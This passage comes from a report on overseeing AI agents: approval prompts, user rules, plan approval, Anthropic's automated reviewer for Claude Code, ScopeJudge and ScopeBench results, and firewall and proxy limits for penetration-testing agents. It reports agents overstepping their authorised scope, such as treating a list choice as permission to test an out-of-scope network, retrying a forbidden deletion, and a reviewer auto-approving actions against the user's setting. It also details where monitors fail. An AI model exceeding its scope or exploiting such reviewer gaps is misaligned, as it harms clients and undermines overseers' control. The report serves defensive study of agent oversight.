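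The students saw one added trial for every five ordinary ones. At that rate, an operator who reviews 30 real prompts a night would also see six seeded proposals, which would add 12 minutes of work at two minutes each. One or two a night would be enough to measure attentiveness over time, but perhaps too few to change what the operator expects.

Other evidence on this method is less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed targets, and only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, though they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did no better than having two people screen each image. However, a second reviewer is expensive, and Becker and colleagues report that studies disagree about whether one reduces the effect of rarity.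 They also report that a forced delay before answering did not eliminate the effect, so temporarily disabling the "approve" button is probably a weak safeguard.

Some evidence supports training and incentives. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports that people became better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones after practising without a specific target. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, although rarity still affected them more than reward did. An employer could give operators credit for catching seeded proposals, provided that it also counts the harmless proposals they refuse, because otherwise the easiest way to earn credit would be to reject most of the proposals in the test.

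## Rules, automated reviewers and network limits in place of prompts

Seeded proposals and better incentives may help operators answer prompts well. Another approach is to send operators fewer prompts and let something else decide on the remaining actions. There are four main ways to do this.

| Method | What it decides | Information it lacks | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | Every later action that matches a pattern | The circumstances of each action | The pattern is too broad |
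| Approval of a whole plan | The goal, the methods and the known targets | Whatever the agent discovers afterwards | The agent stretches the approval to cover new targets |
| Automated reviewer | Each action as it comes up | Facts missing from the record it reads | It mistakes a loosely related instruction for permission |
| Network limit | Which addresses traffic can reach | What the traffic does when it arrives | The address list is wrong, or traffic takes an uncovered route |

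In their July 2026 review, Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents with 21 research proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. Three aims recurred in the proposals: little work for the user (12 proposals), precisely defined rules (11), and enforcement that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement (12). None of the 21 fully achieved all three. The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. In Claude's chat app, a model sometimes approved an action by itself even though the user had chosen "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner could only test the products from the outside, in May and June 2026, and the products may have changed since.

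Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission. That would be a serious gap in a penetration test, because the client can withdraw permission at any time.

### Standing rules

A standing rule makes the platform allow, refuse or ask about every action of a certain kind. "Never contact 192.0.2.90 before 03:00" is precise enough for software to apply, but many rules that people write are much looser. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can run other commands. If both figures are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who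 had written a rule had permitted almost anything.

Such a rule defeats review because the agent can run a scan or a deletion inside a Python program without a prompt. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. An old rule may therefore approve risky commands for someone who left auto mode to check them by hand.

The August 2026 experiment *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested whether people without software backgrounds could protect themselves by writing their own rules. The analysis covered 113 US residents, who each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

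One group of participants approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had decided beforehand which actions to allow and which to ask the participant about. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action (34 people) | Automated review (44) | Own rules (35) |
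|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After adjustment, the people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between them and the automated-review group was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but they may well have saved no time.

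The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left most decisions to prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, 133 ran because the participant approved them at a prompt, and only 15 because of an "allow" rule. All the private-data actions that day were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking any legitimate action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

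When prompted about an overreach action, people with their own rules approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. The experiment can't explain the difference, partly because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw. Recruitment also continued for the rules group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar among the 94 people analysed from the initial sample. No real money or messages were at stake.

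A penetration test operator has an advantage over these participants because the client's agreement lists the off-limits machines in advance. That makes "never" rules easy to write. It doesn't help much with permitted but risky actions, for which "ask" will again look like the cautious answer.

### Approval of a whole plan

An operator who approves a plan can judge the order and timing of the work as well as each step. Cobalt, a security-testing company, uses a form of plan approval. According to its documentation, the scope, targets, login identities, depth and approval gates of its autonomous test are settled before the test begins.

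Approving a plan limits the agent only if software can compare later actions with the plan. "Test the stock system" is too vague for that. A more specific plan might list service scans of 192.0.2.80 to 192.0.2.95, at up to 50 attempts a second, between 22:00 and 01:30. The platform can then run every proposed action that fits the plan and send anything else to the operator, including a scan of a newly discovered machine. Such a plan works as a set of narrow rules that expire when the test ends.

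Without that comparison, the agent has to interpret what the operator approved. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, one agent treated a tester's choice from a list as authorisation to test an out-of-scope network. An error in an approved plan could also lead an agent to test such a network, and to continue for hours. Users reject plans far more often than individual commands, but nobody knows how many errors in plans they miss.

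### How Anthropic's automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code judges each action separately. As the company described it in March 2026, the process works like this:

1. A separate check scans the text that the agent reads, such as web pages and command output. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the check adds a warning to the text.
2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules let through file reads, searches, edits inside the project folder and anything that a narrow user rule allows.
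3. A language model, the reviewer, gives a quick yes or no on everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If it blocks, the same model considers the action again, this time reasoning in writing, and makes the final decision.
5. An allowed action runs. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block.
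6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the session has no user to ask, it ends.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not read the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the output of tools, which might contain planted instructions. In the retailer's test, the reviewer would therefore have no reason to object to a proposed scan of 192.0.2.90 at 02:00, because it would not see the web pages that identify the machine as the backup server and give the time of the backup.

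Anthropic tested the process on 10,000 real actions by its own staff. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the written reasoning reduced this to 0.4%. However, the extra step also raised the share of bad actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate with written reasoning could be from about 9% to 30%.

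In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's history. This kind of error would be serious in penetration testing, where a scan's legality depends on the owner's consent.

Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. In its August post, Anthropic reports that the safety company Apollo Research attacked the reviewer with artificial examples, and that the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7% after changes. Anthropic has also added a category of "hard denies", which are actions the reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run it themselves. An out-of-scope scan would belong in this category.

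### Harm in real coding sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded any harm from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of grade 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

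Users chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have contained different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode to work on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if both kinds of review are equally good. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives the agent more time to cause harm.

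How sessions were selected could also distort the result. If the safety systems flag a session because the agent attempted something dangerous that the reviewer then blocked, the session counts as harmless and lowers auto mode's percentage. Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from commands that a broad standing rule approved without a prompt. The comparison is reasonable evidence that auto mode did no worse than manual approval as people actually use it, but much weaker evidence about how auto mode compares with careful human review.

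### Automated review of penetration tests

An automated reviewer made for coding would reject many of the actions in an ordinary penetration test. By default, Anthropic's reviewer blocks the agent from searching stored credentials for one that works, and it treats only the user's open code project as trusted. In a penetration test, using a password found during the test may be authorised, and every target is outside the project. The operator can relax these settings, but the reviewer also needs the terms of the client's agreement to distinguish a permitted scan of 192.0.2.80 from an unauthorised scan of 192.0.2.180.

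*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how much those terms matter, using 4,897 actions from 100 agent runs on practice web-security tasks designed to tempt agents out of scope. Five professional penetration testers labelled every action, and a majority judged 7.7% of them to be violations. Eight language models then reviewed the same actions. With only a general safety policy, the median model caught 0.5% of the violations. When the models also had the user's instructions, which stated the scope, they caught between 60% and 94%.

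The researchers recommend two configurations. The cheaper one uses the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which caught 87% of violations, and half of its flags were correct. The other uses Claude Opus 4.8, which caught 94%, but only 39% of its flags were correct. These results imply that GLM-5.2 wrongly flagged about 7% of legitimate actions and Claude Opus 4.8 about 12.5%, far above the 0.4% that Anthropic found in coding.

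A false-alarm rate of a few per cent matters when unauthorised proposals are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are unauthorised. A reviewer catches 89% of those, as Anthropic's did in the experiment with 1,053 testers, and is assumed to flag 5% of the legitimate ones. The number it flags is:

0.89 × 10 + 0.05 × 990 = 8.9 + 49.5 ≈ 58

Only about nine of the 58 are real. The table repeats the calculation with the measured rates.

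| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarms | Proposals flagged | Real violations flagged | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, on coding actions | 83% | 0.4% | 12 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Worked example | 89% | 5% | 58 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| GLM-5.2, on penetration testing | 87% | 7% | 78 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, on penetration testing | 94% | 12.5% | 133 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Even 133 prompts are far fewer than 1,000. However, Claude Code returns to manual approval after 20 blocks. That limit suits coding, but at the rates in the worked example, a penetration-testing session would reach it after about 340 proposals, with two-thirds of the test still to run.

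The platform must also decide what to do with flagged proposals. If it refuses all 58, it stops about nine of the 10 violations but also blocks about 50 legitimate actions. If it sends them to the operator, any violation the operator approves still goes ahead. In the experiment on permission policies, the model submitted all seven overreach actions to the participants for approval, and they approved 46% of them. If operators did the same, they would stop only about five of the 10 violations. A trained tester with the agreement at hand should do better than members of the public in a simulation.

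It therefore makes sense to refuse clear violations and ask a person only when the scope is uncertain. Uncertain cases are fairly common. The five testers in *ScopeJudge* disagreed on 11.9% of the actions. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes using the automated reviewer's estimate of its certainty to decide when to ask. If the client has excluded staging.example.com and the agent finds internal-staging.example.com, a score near 50% would send the question to a human. The method helps only if the reviewer's scores are reliable.

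*ScopeJudge* reports results from practice tasks and does not test whether text planted on a target could mislead the reviewer, which is a real risk for the configurations that read tool output.

### Blocking out-of-scope traffic

Stating the scope more firmly to the agent is a poor substitute for enforcing it. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley et al., 2026) tested eight models on 30 security tasks that no agent could complete without breaking the stated scope. The models stayed in scope in 34% to 87% of runs, and formal rules of engagement worked no better overall than a casual message. Violations should be less common in real tests, which usually offer some permitted way forward.

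A network limit doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. In the retailer's test, a firewall between the agent and the internet could allow traffic only to 192.0.2.1 through 192.0.2.100, and only between 22:00 and 04:00. The scan of 192.0.2.180 would then fail even if the reviewer allowed it and the operator approved it. Repeated attempts would fail too. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a coding agent attempted a forbidden deletion seven times, and a gate outside the agent refused it every time.

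*Permission Denied* (2026) describes thorough network limits for coding agents. All of the agent's traffic must pass through a proxy that forwards connections only to destinations on a fixed list. A firewall rejects traffic that does not go through the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent starts. Before the agent begins, automated tests attempt forbidden connections, try several ways around the block and check that permitted connections still work.

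Penetration testers should copy the probes, but the one that checks the block should target an out-of-scope machine that the testing company owns, because contacting 192.0.2.180 would be unauthorised if the block failed.

Probes are worthwhile because other tests can miss faults in limits. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes a testing tool that reads its scope from a signed authorisation. The tool passed 312 automated software tests and removed an unauthorised host from its list of targets. But when the main target was unauthorised, it began reconnaissance anyway and logged the start as allowed.

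A firewall also has little information about what it lets through. *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that installing a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker can both appear as a connection to an address on the same port. A proxy that reads each web request can make finer distinctions, such as allowing the agent to view the retailer's orders but not cancel them. But it must decrypt the traffic, and many scans aren't web requests. Neither the firewall nor the proxy would stop the 02:00 scan of the backup server, which is in scope and within the agreed hours.

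Rules based on names or addresses can also permit actions against the wrong machine. If the retailer's web shop moves to a hosting company's machine during the test, a rule based on the shop's name will permit actions against that machine. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a proxy that prevents one version of this problem by rejecting a permitted name if it leads to an internal address. Private addresses such as 10.20.4.0 are ambiguous because thousands of organisations use the same ones. If the tester's connection to the logistics company drops, the same address may lead to a machine on the tester's own office network. OWASP requires APTS platforms to handle both problems from Tier 1, under "IP Range Validation and RFC 1918 Awareness" (RFC 1918 is the document that defines private addresses) and "Domain Scope Validation and Wildcard Handling".

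Network limits are hardest to enforce once the agent gains control of a machine inside the client's network, because its next scan may start from that machine and never pass through the tester's firewall. The limits then need enforcement inside the client's network too, either by the client's own firewalls or by a gateway that receives all the agent's internal traffic and checks each destination.

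Network limits make a test safer but can make a reviewer's flags less informative. If eight of the 10 unauthorised proposals in the worked example target addresses outside the scope, and the firewall blocks all eight, the reviewer's expected misses fall from 1.1 to about 0.2. The reviewer still flags about 51 of the other 992 proposals, but fewer than two of those are unauthorised. An operator who receives the flags would see an unauthorised proposal only about once in 29 prompts, and people tend to miss targets that are this rare.

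### Whether a named person should still approve

Those who would replace most prompts argue that a person who approves nearly everything provides little protection. Caldwell and colleagues add that one person can't review every action as the number of agents grows, and that fatigue doesn't affect a model. Anthropic acted on a similar view when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Michael and Roesner also want less reliance on prompts, but they prefer fixed enforcement that users can see and change to review by another model.

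The opposing view is that some decisions need a person who can answer for them. As the Gusto engineer in Vorwerck's article put it, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Most of the testers Yu and colleagues surveyed would keep humans involved even if a tool could do the whole job, mainly to control risk. APTS requires a human decision before irreversible actions, whatever the tool's level of autonomy.

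Logging the approver's name makes someone accountable but doesn't necessarily prevent harm. If a scan disables the retailer's tills, the retailer can use the log to find out whom to ask about it, but the recorded name didn't protect the tills if the approver answered in two seconds. People might be more careful when they expect to answer for a decision, but none of the approval experiments compared named approvers with anonymous ones.

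The argument for human approval is stronger where the person has authority or knowledge that the software lacks. An automated reviewer can estimate the chance that a scan will disrupt a retailer's tills, but only the retailer can accept that risk. The retailer may also know that one server failed last week. Hundreds of routine scans require neither this authority nor this knowledge, and asking people to approve them uses up the attention they need for the rare important request.

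Many companies divide the work this way. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer uses auto mode for all his coding but checks by hand any code review that Claude sends to a colleague. Engineers there also ban the most dangerous commands outright. An engineer at Garner Health, a healthcare company, has told the automated reviewer never to approve messages to other people.

Anthropic advises reviewing high-stakes production changes by hand. Penetration tests often run on production systems, so following this advice strictly would bring back a large share of the prompts. A narrower reading that suits the work better would have a person approve actions that change a production machine or could plausibly stop it, such as creating an account or scanning the till servers. Fixed limits and an automated reviewer would handle slow scans of machines that the client has said can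 take the load.
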